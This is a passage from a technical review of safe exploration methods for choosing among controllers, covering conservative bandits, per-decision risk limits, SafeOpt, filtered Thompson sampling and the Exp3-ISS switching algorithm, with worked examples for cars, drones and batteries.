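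| Search data | Accurate clicks, no check | Accurate clicks, with check | Near-random clicks, no check | Near-random clicks, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | +0.118 | +0.100 | +0.085 | 0.000 |
| Yahoo Webscope | +0.073 | +0.067 | +0.040 | 0.000 |
| Istella-s | +0.063 | +0.062 | −0.014 | 0.000 |

With accurate clicks, the check reduced performance only slightly. With near-random clicks, the algorithm almost never used new policies, which avoided a loss on one data set but missed the gains on the other two.

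Deploying new policies also improved learning in a separate task, classifying newsgroup posts with noisy feedback. After a million rounds, the algorithm reached a test score of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for a method that learned only from the baseline's choices.

Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version without confidence bounds, which switched as soon as the new policy's estimated reward was higher. They report that this version was just as safe in all their experiments and often improved faster, so the experiments do not show that the bounds are necessary. The bounds may matter more when failures are rare and severe, since a log can then look good simply because no failure has happened yet. The experiments did not include failures of this kind.

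### Logged data and silent parallel running

The off-policy estimate needs a known, positive probability for every choice the new policy might make. In the classification experiments, Jagerman and colleagues therefore used a baseline that sometimes chose at random. The guarantee compares the new policy with this baseline, whose loss already includes the harm from its random choices. On a car, choosing at random would mean driving with controllers that might be unsafe.

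Frequent switching makes the estimate even harder. If the selector makes ten choices during a run and the outcome depends on all of them, the estimate must use the probability of the whole sequence. If the selector chooses between two controllers by coin toss each time, each sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a matching run counts 1,024 times and the estimate becomes very noisy.

Engineers can also run a new controller alongside the baseline, giving it the same sensor readings but not letting the machine carry out its commands. This is an easy way to find software crashes, late commands and obviously absurd ones. It also shows where the two controllers disagree, but not what would have happened under the new one. If the baseline steers 2 degrees left and the new controller would have steered 5, the recording shows only what happened after the machine steered 2 degrees. After steering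 5 degrees, the new controller might have corrected itself a moment later or left the lane.

The recorded outcome applies to both controllers only if their commands agree throughout the run. Otherwise, the engineer needs an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings to work out what outcome the other controller would have produced.

### Why a reward budget does not cap crashes

A 10% limit on lost reward can allow many more violations than the baseline commits. Suppose the reward is 1 for a run without a violation and 0 otherwise, and the baseline violates the safety specification in 1% of runs. With α at 0.1, the selector may average a reward of 0.891, which is a violation rate of 10.9%, nearly eleven times the baseline's. To hold the rate to 1.1%, the owner would have to set α at about 0.001. Each trial of a controller that might always fail would then require 989 baseline runs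 first.

The selector can also use up its budget all at once. After 9,000 baseline rounds in the first example, the budget is 810, enough for 1,000 consecutive rounds with a controller that earns nothing. Giving a crash a large negative reward does not solve this. If the engineer rates the loss of the machine at −800, the budget of 810 still allows one lost machine. A larger penalty only increases the number of baseline rounds needed before the budget allows a crash.

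Unused loss allowance also carries over between contexts. A selector can build it up on dry roads and use it in heavy rain, where the passengers gain nothing from the earlier caution. The total allowance keeps growing, in the example from 900 units of reward after 10,000 rounds to 90,000 after a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a tighter limit, under which the expected total loss relative to the baseline may grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the limit to each step separately, so no unused allowance carries over.

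Wu and colleagues' limit also applies to average rewards, so the rewards actually received may fall below it by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards received, but good rounds can still offset bad ones.

If the reward combines speed and safety, extra crashes may not trigger the limit, because a new controller that saves time on every run but crashes slightly more often can get a higher reward than the baseline. Pandit and colleagues point out that conservative bandits only compare performance with a baseline, whereas the algorithms in their own field keep a separate cost within a fixed budget. Comparing performance with a baseline also doesn't show that the baseline is safe.

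### Losses that later runs can make up for

A budget makes sense when a good run can make up for a bad one, as with energy or delay. Suppose a building's usual heating controller uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day and the owner accepts 5% more in total. Each day with the usual controller leaves 5 kilowatt-hours of the allowance unused. If a new controller might use up to 180 in a day, a trial could exceed the daily allowance of 105 by 75, so the usual controller has to run for 15 days first. A wasteful trial costs some money, but savings from a better controller can make up for it. The owner can also estimate the baseline's performance from years of bills.

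Comfort can work in the same way if the discomfort is mild and brief, but it may be hard to measure. Passengers may find it easier to say which of two rides was smoother than to score either one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb and Ghavamzadeh, 2026) shows that applying the check of Kazerouni and colleagues unchanged to such comparisons can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the selector knows exactly how good the baseline is. The paper's algorithm for linear models pairs the baseline with an informative alternative whenever it has to fall back, so it keeps learning in those rounds.

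On a machine that can also cause serious harm, an engineer could use one mechanism to limit lost performance and another to prevent the harm. A warehouse robot might use a conservative bandit to limit the total delay from trying new controllers, while a Simplex switch checks every command for collisions. Trying a new controller could then slow some deliveries, within the delay limit, but would not cause a collision as long as the switch works.

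## Limiting the risk of every single decision

A budget on total loss lets a selector make one very dangerous choice after many harmless ones. A stricter rule sets a limit τ on the violation probability of whichever controller the selector uses, in every round and in every context. The selector only has estimates of these probabilities, so it can keep to the limit only with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(v(c_t,x_t)\le\tau\ \text{ for all } t\le T\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

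Here τ is the risk that a run goes wrong under a permitted controller, and δ is the chance that the selector uses a forbidden controller because its estimates are wrong. If τ is 1%, a selector that stays within the limit for 10,000 runs may still cause about 100 violations.

It also matters whether δ covers the whole period or each round separately. With a 5% allowance per round, the selector could exceed the limit in 500 of 10,000 rounds. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) shrink the allowance in proportion to 1/*t*², so the total never exceeds 10% however long their simulation runs.

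### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose a car has a trusted fallback controller and a new controller that has never run. Two possible worlds differ only in that the new controller never violates the specification in one and always violates it in the other.

Suppose a new controller is either perfect or bad. Until it runs, the data are the same in both cases, so the selector behaves the same way. If the controller is bad, the probability that the selector ever uses it must be at most δ. The first use comes before any evidence about the controller, so the same limit applies if the controller is perfect. With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the selector never uses a perfect controller, however long it operates. If that controller would save a minute per run, the selector loses at least 9,500 minutes of savings on average over 10,000 runs.

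The argument applies to every algorithm, so a better one does not help. Khezeli and Bitar regard it as obvious that nobody can guarantee this kind of safety without further assumptions. Most papers assume a known option that stays strictly within the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), for example, justifies this assumption by the risk of deploying arbitrary policies without such an option. But the car in the example already has one, and its selector is still stuck. Unless there is a reason to think that the bad world is impossible, such as earlier tests in a simulator or a link between the new controller and others already used, the rule has to change.

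### Controllers that share parameters

Options can be linked by a common set of unknown weights. Khezeli and Bitar give the example of a clinical trial in which each option is a mixture of treatments, described by a list of numbers *x*. The expected benefit is θᵀ*x*, with the same unknown θ for all mixtures, so a patient's response to one mixture gives some information about the others.

The learner knows a baseline mixture with an expected benefit of at least *b*₀, and has to stay above a lower limit *b* in every round. The slack *b*₀ − *b* determines how far it can explore. It shifts the safe mixture a small way towards a random one:

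$$x=(1-\rho)\,x_{\text{safe}}+\rho\,x_{\text{random}},\qquad \rho\le\frac{b_0-b}{D}$$

where *D* is an upper bound on the difference in expected benefit between any two mixtures. The shift costs at most ρ*D*, so the new mixture stays above the limit whatever θ is. In the paper's simulation, *b*₀ is 2.24, the limit is 80% of that, and *D* is 2. The slack is therefore 0.448, and ρ can be up to 0.224. Without slack, ρ would be zero and the learner could never leave the baseline.

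As data accumulate, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound for every mixture. It uses the mixture that looks best once the algorithm has explored enough and that mixture's lower bound reaches the limit. Otherwise it keeps exploring around the mixture with the highest lower bound instead of the original baseline. Its regret after *T* rounds is at most of order √*T* log *T*. In 250 simulations, the algorithm stayed above the limit in every round. The conservative algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, which only limits the total loss, fell below the limit early on, though its regret was lower at first.

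Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, need no separate baseline. They assume a known limit on the size of the weights, from which the learner can work out a small set of actions that are safe for all possible weights. It first draws actions at random from this set. It then builds a confidence ellipsoid *C* for the weights μ and permits the actions in

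$$\{x:\ v^\top Bx\le c\ \text{ for every } v\in C\}$$

where the matrix *B* and the limit *c* are known. Among these, it chooses the action with the lowest optimistic loss. It is thus optimistic about performance and cautious about safety, whereas the selector of Gohari and colleagues was optimistic about both.

This caution can increase regret, because the best safe action may lie outside the permitted set for a long time. How long depends on the safety gap, the distance between the limit and the constraint value of the best safe action. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, the length of the first phase only needs to grow like log *T*, and the regret is of order √*T*, ignoring logarithms. Halving the gap makes this phase about four times as long. If the gap is zero or unknown, the regret bound is of order *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this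 raises the bound from 1,000 to 10,000.

Amani and colleagues left open whether the slower rate can be avoided. Their learner never observes the constraint value, so it has to infer it from the losses. According to Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, a 2021 method achieves the √*T* rate when the learner also observes the cost of each action it takes.

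### SafeOpt and a test on a drone

Test results for one controller can also limit the estimated risk of similar ones. For example, a controller's gain is a number that sets how strongly it reacts. Suppose an engineer knows that changing the gain by 0.01 changes the violation probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a tested gain has a violation probability of at most 0.4% and the limit is 1%, every gain within 0.06 of it is safe to try. Each successful test can extend the safe range.

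SafeOpt is an algorithm based on this idea. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted it to tune a drone's controller. Their version replaces the fixed limit on the rate of change with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the performance of each setting, with a margin of error that grows with the distance from tested settings. It works as follows:

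1. The algorithm starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe, even if it performs poorly.
2. It counts a setting as safe if the predicted performance minus two standard deviations is above a threshold.
3. Among the safe settings, it looks for those that might be the best and those whose test might reveal further safe settings.
4. It tests the one with the most uncertain performance and updates the model.

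Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which had to move one metre sideways. The algorithm tuned two gains of the position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations. The researchers had deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 five-second experiments, the algorithm found a smooth, fast controller without testing a combination below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

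The paper describes the threshold as slightly worse than the initial controller's performance, because otherwise the algorithm could not classify any neighbouring setting as safe. The printed formula seems to have a sign error, since it would put the initial controller below the threshold.

The result is impressive for so little flight time, but 30 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Even if the model is right, a setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the threshold has a 2.3% chance of performing below it. The model also depends on a hand-picked value for how quickly performance can change from one setting to the next. If performance changes faster than that, the algorithm may count an unsafe setting as safe.

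SafeOpt also finds only the best setting that it can reach through safe ones. If a band of unsafe gains separates the starting point from a better region, SafeOpt does not reach that region. Amani and colleagues note that methods of this kind have convergence proofs but no regret bounds.

The model can also include features of the context, such as wind speed. Tests in light wind would then provide evidence about slightly stronger wind, and the algorithm could extend the safe range to include it.

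### Filtering Thompson sampling

Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied video uploads at Facebook in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*. Higher quality makes a file larger and the upload more likely to fail, so they wanted to raise quality without making uploads much less reliable than under the existing policy.

In each round, the algorithm draws one model of quality and reliability from its current probability distribution. It discards every option whose reliability, according to this model, is less than 1 − α times that of the baseline's choice, then picks the highest-quality option from the rest. The limit applies to each upload because, under a limit on the total, the algorithm could make high-quality uploads less reliable for some users and offset this with other uploads.

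The filter does not guarantee safety, since a lucky draw can make a bad option look acceptable. Suppose an engineer uses the same kind of filter with a 1% limit on the violation probability and starts by assuming that every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely. An untried controller then passes in 1% of rounds. If its first run ends in a violation, its chance of passing falls to 0.01% per round. A controller that always fails would cause at most about 1.6 violations on average in 10,000 rounds. The filter avoids the two-worlds problem by allowing a few unsafe trials, and their number depends on the starting distribution.

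In 1,000 simulated problems with 100 options each, the filter learned to meet the limit with high probability but occasionally broke it. A conservative algorithm that limited only the total broke the per-round limit in more than 40% of rounds for larger values of α. Another, which applied a strict confidence bound in each round, never broke the limit but hardly moved away from the baseline. Daulton and colleagues offer no proof that their method is safe. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) later proved that a version for linear constraints keeps every action safe with probability at least 1 − δ and that its regret grows roughly with √*T*. This version again explores from a known safe action.

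### Occasional use of an untried controller

The selector can also choose at random and apply the limit to the average risk of the random choice. Suppose the fallback controller has a 0.1% risk, the limit is 1%, and the new controller might always fail. If the selector uses the new controller with probability *q*, the limit requires

$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.001\le 0.01\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\le\frac{0.009}{0.999}\approx 0.9\%$$

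In 10,000 decisions, the new controller would run about 90 times. If it always failed, it would cause 90 violations and the fallback controller would cause about 10 more, for a total of 1% of all decisions. A sensible selector would stop choosing the new controller long before it had failed 90 times.

After more trials without a violation, the selector can use the new controller more often. For each number of such trials, the table shows the highest risk still plausible at 95% confidence and the share of decisions in which the limit then permits the new controller.

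| Trials without a violation | Highest plausible risk | Permitted share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 32% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100% |

A controller that never fails reaches full use after about 1,700 decisions, and one that sometimes fails takes longer. Even a controller with a 0.5% risk of violation, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without one. The 1,700 decisions also cover only one context, so testing one controller separately in each of the 140 lane-keeping contexts would take about 240,000 decisions.

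This method caps the expected risk of each decision, but it does not make any single trial safe. Once the random draw has picked the new controller, the passengers face that controller's full risk, which may be 100%. Hu and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the probabilities the selector sets before the draw, and that the action it then draws can exceed the limit.

If the selector instead used the new controller on every 111th run, the expected number of violations would be the same, but the rule would forbid it because everyone would know in advance which runs were dangerous. The random draw spreads the risk evenly over all passengers without preventing any crashes, so whether it makes a moral difference is debatable.

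How long each decision lasts also matters. If the selector decides once a second and a trip lasts 100 seconds, a 1% risk per decision can add up to a 63% risk per trip. An engineer who wants to limit the risk per trip has to apply the calculation to the whole trip.

Hu and colleagues develop the idea of occasional use into a complete algorithm for contextual bandits. In each round, the algorithm keeps every cost function that fits the data well enough. It considers only random choices whose expected cost stays within the limit even under the worst of these functions. In the first round there are no data, so if one of the possible cost functions makes failure certain, the calculation is the one above. Expected cost is calculated separately for each context, so a low risk on dry roads cannot offset a high one on wet roads. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm keeps to the limit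 in every round and its regret over *T* rounds is of order √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the engineer has a credible estimate of how well each controller will perform, unpromising controllers can be tested by randomizing between them and promising ones, so that the expected reward stays acceptable. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a safe option worth 0 and four untried options with expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A learner can pick the first with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the average is then exactly 0. If it tries the two promising options on their own first and both turn out badly, it can never test the other two, because it has no good option left to offset them. This plan requires a correct prior distribution of rewards and a single trial that fully reveals an option's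 reward. The second condition fails for controllers, because one run without a violation is only weak evidence against a 5% risk.

### The price of a per-round limit

*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) studies options that share no parameters. Its algorithm mixes the choice it would otherwise make with a known strategy that is strictly within the limit. The paper also proves a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that keeps to the limit. One term of this bound is proportional to √*T*/ρ, where ρ now stands for the margin by which the safe strategy stays below the limit.

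With a limit of 1% and a fallback risk of 0.1%, the margin is 0.9 percentage points. If the fallback risk were 0.9%, the margin would be 0.1 points and this term would be nine times as large, other things being equal. As the margin approaches zero, the selector can explore less and less, as in the example of the two worlds. The algorithm's upper bound also suggests that the limit reduces performance only slightly when the safe strategy performs almost as well as the best one.

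Genalti and colleagues measure regret against the best random strategy whose average risk is within the limit, and this strategy may use an unsafe option as often as the limit permits. Suppose a fast controller has a known risk of 20%, the fallback has a risk of 0.1%, and the limit is 1%. The best strategy may then keep using the fast controller in 4.5% of runs, even after there is nothing left to learn. An engineer who accepts dangerous runs only to learn from them would need a separate rule against this.

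*Prudent-Banker* (2026) gives a lower bound on regret under a weaker requirement, safety relative to a baseline, and the bound also covers delayed outcomes. This requirement multiplies the unavoidable regret by a factor that does not shrink as the number of rounds grows. The result does not establish how much a separate limit on every decision would increase regret.

### Expected cost and actual cost

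Most of these methods limit the expected value of a quantity such as temperature, but the actual value can be much higher. For example, a battery with a limit of 60 degrees overheats in 31% of rounds if its temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, published in August 2026, limit the actual cost instead. Their learner chooses a dose α between 0 and 1, and the cost is

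$$C=g(\alpha)\,\big(c(x)+\text{noise}\big)$$

where *g* is a known, increasing function with *g*(0) = 0. A higher dose therefore increases both the average cost and its variation. The learner must keep *C* below τ with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. For this it is enough that

$$g(\alpha)\Big(c(x)+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau$$

where κ measures the noise. Suppose the average cost at full dose is 0.5, κ is 0.3, the limit is 0.4 and δ is 1%. A limit on the expected cost would permit *g*(α) = 0.8, at which the actual cost exceeds 0.4 half the time if the noise is symmetric. The stricter rule permits only 0.28. With normally distributed noise, the actual cost then exceeds the limit in about 0.12% of rounds, well below the permitted 1%, because the rule has to work for other kinds of noise as well.

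Since *c*(*x*) is unknown, the learner uses its highest plausible value, together with an optimistic estimate of the reward. In the linear case the regret is of order *d*√*T*, ignoring logarithms, where *d* is the number of context features. The algorithm needs no separate fallback because a dose of zero is always safe. The known limits on the weights and contexts give it a small range of doses to start with.

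In the tests, the new algorithm, which tried to limit the actual cost in each round, exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. An algorithm that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, most often when the limit was tightest. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 12% to 23%.) The comparison shows how much it matters whether an algorithm limits actual or expected cost, but it doesn't show which algorithm learns better.

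Dragazis and Pacchiano also used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth when they tested the algorithm on the rest. The test shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that real batteries satisfy them.

One of these assumptions is that large deviations are extremely rare, as under a normal distribution. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million therefore increases the margin for noise by only 73%. A neural controller that usually steers well but occasionally mistakes a shadow for a lane marking may violate this assumption.

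For a yes-or-no safety specification, limiting the expected cost is equivalent to limiting the actual cost with high probability. The cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of a violation. Limiting it to 1% is the same as keeping the actual cost below 1 with at least 99% probability. The two kinds of limit differ for quantities such as temperature, force or distance to an obstacle.

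### A few unrelated neural controllers

The methods make different demands, and several are hard to meet with a handful of separately trained networks.

| Method | Main requirement | A few unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe linear bandits | Known features and shared weights that predict the safety of every option | Only if somebody finds such features |
| SafeOpt | Similar settings perform similarly | Not from one network to another, but possibly for a setting within one network |
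| Filtered Thompson sampling | A sensible starting distribution and tolerance for some unsafe trials | Usable, but without a safety guarantee |
| Occasional use | A fallback risk known to be below the limit | Usable, but individual trials may be dangerous |
| Limit on actual cost | A dose with a known effect, harmless at zero, and no heavy-tailed noise | Possible only if engineers create such a dose |

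Blending the outputs of two networks does not establish how one network's performance relates to the other's. In a linear model, moving 22% of the way from one treatment mixture to another has a predictable effect, but two blended steering commands can cancel each other out.

Evidence about a network can still carry over from one context to another, as it does from dry roads to light rain in the logistic model of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues. A selector could start using the network in contexts where it is known to be safe and extend its use from there, but the first run would need some other justification.

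Engineers could also create a dose, for example by capping the car's speed while a new network is driving. At a standstill the network can do little harm, and a test at walking pace might justify one at a slightly higher speed. This seems to me the most natural way to use SafeOpt with a neural controller, but risk would have to increase smoothly with speed, and a network might fail suddenly at a speed that blurs the camera image.

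Using the new controller only occasionally is the least demanding approach, but it requires knowing the fallback controller's risk. Showing that this risk is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and Hu and colleagues assume that the risk is the same in every context. If it were actually 0.5% in heavy rain, using the new controller in 0.9% of decisions could raise the total risk there to 1.4%, above the limit.

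Evidence from a simulator can shorten the process. If simulated tests, with an allowance for differences from the real road, show that the new controller's risk is at most 5%, the selector can use it in 18% of decisions from the start instead of 0.9%. If they show that the risk is at most 1%, the selector can use the controller without limit, and safety on the road then depends on the allowance being large enough.

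## When a bad controller leaves the system in a bad state

The limits on single decisions assume that a controller's risk depends only on the context. But on a machine that keeps running, each controller starts with the machine in the state the previous one left it, so trying a bad controller can spoil the results of every later one.

### Policy regret

Suppose a good controller halves a drone's distance from its target at every step, and a bad one doubles it. The drone starts 1 centimetre away. The selector uses the bad controller for five steps, which takes the drone to 32 centimetres, and then uses the good one for the rest of the flight. The distances after each step add up to 62 centimetres under the bad controller and 32 under the good one, for a total of 94. If the selector had used the good controller from the start, the total would have been 1 centimetre.

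Ordinary regret compares controllers from the position the drone has actually reached. It totals 46.5 centimetres, all from the five bad steps, because the selector makes the best available choice after that. Policy regret compares the selector with a flight in which the good controller was in charge from the beginning. It totals 93 centimetres, twice as much, because it also includes the loss caused by the good controller having to start from a bad state.

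Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, use policy regret to judge a selector whose candidates include some dangerous controllers. Let *x* now stand for the machine's state, such as its position, speed and tilt, and *u* for the command. The policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\text{cost}_t(x_t,u_t)\Big]-\min_{c}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\text{cost}_t\big(x_t^{(c)},u_t^{(c)}\big)$$

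where the second sum follows the path the machine would have taken if controller *c* had run from the start. The minimum covers only controllers that stabilise the machine.

### What it means to stabilise a machine

A controller stabilises a machine if it brings the state back towards the target after a disturbance. Li and colleagues make this exact with a decaying limit. If the controller runs for *t* steps, the deviation must satisfy

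$$\|x_t\|\le a\,\rho^{t}\,\|x_0\|+\beta w$$

The double bars denote the distance from the target. The constant *a* is at least 1 and allows the deviation to grow at first, while ρ is below 1 and sets how fast the deviation must then shrink. The last term allows for the deviation that the largest disturbance *w*, such as a gust of wind, can sustain.

With *a* = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the limit allows a drone that starts 10 centimetres from its target to be up to 18 centimetres away after one step, 12 after five and 3.3 after seventeen, plus the allowance for disturbances. A controller that meets this limit may still be unsafe, because if there is a wall 15 centimetres away, the drone could hit it in the first step.

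Li and colleagues also define stability for the machine under the selector, including the switches between controllers. They call it finite-gain stable if the total deviation over any period is at most a fixed multiple of the total disturbance plus a constant. The constant cannot grow with time, but the definition does not limit its size.

### How a standard bandit algorithm fails

Exp3 is a standard bandit algorithm for costs that don't follow a fixed probability distribution. It divides each observed cost by the probability of choosing that controller, as in the off-policy estimates above, and adds up the results for each controller. It then picks a controller at random, where each controller's probability falls exponentially as its total rises.

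Li and colleagues test it on a machine whose state is a single number:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.01\,u_t+w_t$$

The disturbance *w* is random, between −0.3 and 0.7, and raises the state by 0.2 per step on average. Each controller computes its command by multiplying the state by a fixed gain *K*. Before the disturbance is added, the state shrinks by 1% per step with *K* = −1, shrinks by 0.3% with *K* = −0.3, and grows by 1% with *K* = 1. The best of the three is *K* = −1, which keeps the state around 20, where the 1% shrinkage balances the average disturbance.

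Exp3 failed to stabilise this machine, although two of the three controllers do so on their own. Choosing among the controllers at random loses much of the stabilising effect of those two. A selector that picked one of the three with equal probability at every step would shrink the state by only 0.1% per step on average, and the average state would settle around 200.

The usual remedy for a bandit problem with memory is to hold each choice for a batch of steps, so that the effect of earlier choices can fade. Batching did not solve the problem either. With the same three controllers, the state showed large spikes. When Li and colleagues replaced *K* = −0.3 with *K* = 0, which makes no correction, the state could grow exponentially.

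Batches fail because each batch's cost still depends heavily on the state left by the previous batch. Suppose the cost is the size of the state, each batch lasts 50 steps, and the disturbance stays at its average.

| Controller | State at the start | State at the end | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (*K* = −1) | 1,000 | 613 | 794 |
| Bad (*K* = 1) | 20 | 46 | 32 |

The good controller removes more than a third of a large deviation at a cost of 794, while the bad one more than doubles a small deviation at a cost of 32. An algorithm that compares these costs rates the bad controller as better. Longer batches would help, but they would also give the bad controller more time to enlarge the state.

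### Exp3-ISS: discarding controllers that exceed a limit

Li and colleagues add a stability certificate, meaning a test that a controller must keep passing to stay in use. They call the result Exp3-ISS, after input-to-state stability, the technical name for the property that the decaying limit expresses. It works as follows:

1. The selector picks a controller at random, using its current probabilities.
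2. It runs this controller for a batch of up to τ steps.
3. After every step, it checks whether the state exceeds the decaying limit, counted from the state at the start of the batch.
4. If so, it ends the batch and permanently discards the controller.
5. It computes the average cost of the batch, updates the probabilities of the remaining controllers and starts the next batch.

The test requires a measurement of the full state. It doesn't require a model of the machine or access to the controllers' internals, so the controllers can be neural networks.

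Suppose *a* is 2, ρ is 0.9 and the allowance for disturbances is 1. A bad controller takes over when the state is 10 and increases it by 10% per step. After three steps the state is 13.3, still below the limit of 15.6. After four steps the state is 14.6, which is above the new limit of 14.1, so the selector discards the controller.

If the same controller takes over at a state of 0.1, the state reaches only about 0.5 in 17 steps, and the controller passes. It would fail in a second batch of the same length if the selector used it again immediately. A controller can therefore pass without being stabilising, because the test only checks that the state stayed within the limit during the batch.

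The batches must be long enough for the inherited deviation to shrink. The theorems require

$$\tau\ge\frac{\log(2\sqrt2\,a)}{-\log\rho}$$

With *a* = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 16.4, so a batch needs at least 17 steps. A controller that passes for 17 steps reduces the inherited deviation to at most a third, apart from the allowance.

### The stability theorem and its exponential term

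The selector detects a failure only after the step that caused it. In their proof, Li and colleagues therefore bound the damage from one bad controller in two parts. Before the last step, the controller was still within the limit, so the deviation was at most *a* times its starting value, plus the allowance. The last step can then multiply it by at most *L*(1 + *L*′), where *L* measures how strongly the machine's next state reacts to its current state and the command, and *L*′ how strongly a controller's command reacts to the state. Together this gives the growth factor

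$$g=L\,(1+L')\,a$$

If the next controller is also bad, it starts from the enlarged state and can multiply it by *g* again. With *m* destabilising controllers, the deviation can grow by a factor of *g* to the power of *m*. The stability theorem states that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|x_t\|\le\beta w\,(T+C_1J)+C_2\,g^{m}\|x_0\|+C_3\,g^{m}(\beta w+u_0)$$

where *J* is the number of batches, *u*₀ limits the size of the commands that controllers give when the machine is exactly at its target, and the *C*s are constants that do not depend on *T*. The terms with *g* to the power of *m* do not grow with time either. Each bad controller can exceed the limit only once, so its effect on the average deviation fades.

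This is reassuring over a long period, but the machine may fail early on. With a growth factor of 3, the deviation can grow 243-fold after five bad controllers in a row and 59,049-fold after ten. A car that starts 1 centimetre from the centre of its lane could be 2.4 metres away after five and 590 metres away after ten. It would leave the road long before reaching 590 metres, and a controller that works well near the centre of the lane could not bring it back. Li and colleagues set *L* and *L*′ to at least 1, so *g* is at least 2*a*. For *a* = 2, *g* is at least 4, and ten bad controllers allow growth by a factor of more than a million.

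These are upper limits, and real controllers may do far less damage before the selector discards them. However, picking several bad controllers in a row need not be rare. *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Kim and Lavaei, 2024) includes a test with 81 controllers, of which 53 destabilise the machine. Exp3-ISS gives all untried controllers the same probability at first. If every bad controller exceeds the limit in its first batch, the first five tried are all bad in about 11% of cases, and the first ten in about 1%.

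A trusted fallback controller can probably prevent most of this growth. Exp3-ISS follows a failed trial with another random choice, because it assumes that nobody knows which candidate is stabilising. With a fallback, the selector could instead run the fallback to bring the system back before the next trial. If *a* is 2, ρ is 0.9 and the growth factor is 4, then, ignoring disturbances, about 20 steps under the fallback undo the growth from one failed trial. The fallback must be able to recover from any state that a single trial can leave the machine in.

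### The regret theorem and its assumptions

The second theorem bounds the policy regret of Exp3-ISS with *N* controllers. If the batch length grows in proportion to the cube root of *T*/*N*, the regret is at most of order

$$N^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+e^{O(m)}$$

ignoring logarithms. The average regret per step falls like 1 over the cube root of *T*, so halving it takes about eight times as many steps. With 81 controllers and a million steps, the first term is about 43,000, compared with 9,000 for the rate √(*NT*) that is typical of bandits without memory. No algorithm can do better than the first term for general bandits with memory, and Li and colleagues think it likely that the same is true for control.

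The second term does not grow with *T*, but it can dominate the bound for a long time. When the cost is the square of the deviation, the proof squares the growth too. With a growth factor of 3 and ten bad controllers, this gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Leaving aside the other factors in the bound, a selector that takes 100 steps per second would need more than a year before this term's contribution fell to an average of 1 per step.

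Both theorems assume that at least one candidate is stabilising and that the engineer knows constants *a*, ρ and β that it satisfies. The regret theorem also requires that, under this controller, two runs with the same disturbances approach each other exponentially fast, even if they began in different states. Without this property, the damage from an early mistake could last indefinitely.

If the constants are too strict, the selector may discard every controller and stop, which would leave a drone in flight without a controller. Li and colleagues suggest loosening the constants and restarting, with a rule for giving up if they become too large. However, looser constants give bad controllers more leeway before the selector discards them. The method's safety therefore depends on knowing fairly precisely how well a suitable controller performs before knowing which controller that is. This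 may be realistic if engineers designed the controllers for a list of possible machines that includes the actual one. It seems harder for a set of neural networks trained on images.

### A simulated quadrotor

Li and colleagues tested Exp3-ISS on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must fly to a target. The 81 candidate controllers had different gains and different estimates of the drone's mass and dimensions. None of the mass estimates needed to be right, because the researchers also wanted to see whether the method copes with inaccurate ones.

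In a comparison of three selectors over 100 trials, Exp3 with batches performed much worse than Exp3-ISS, with large spikes in the distance from the target. The third selector, falsification-based switching, is an older method from control theory that discards controllers when they fail a stability test and stays with the first one that passes. It did better than Exp3-ISS at the beginning because it stopped exploring early. Exp3-ISS later overtook it because the first stabilising controller found is rarely the best one, so the older method's regret kept growing at a constant rate.

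The early part of this comparison matters more than the later part to an owner who mainly wants to avoid dangerous states. Exp3-ISS accepts larger deviations at first in return for lower costs later. This trade makes sense in a simulator or an empty hall, but less so near people. The drone could combine the two methods by first finding a stabilising controller and then exploring others with that controller as a fallback, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

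### Longer batches for slower controllers

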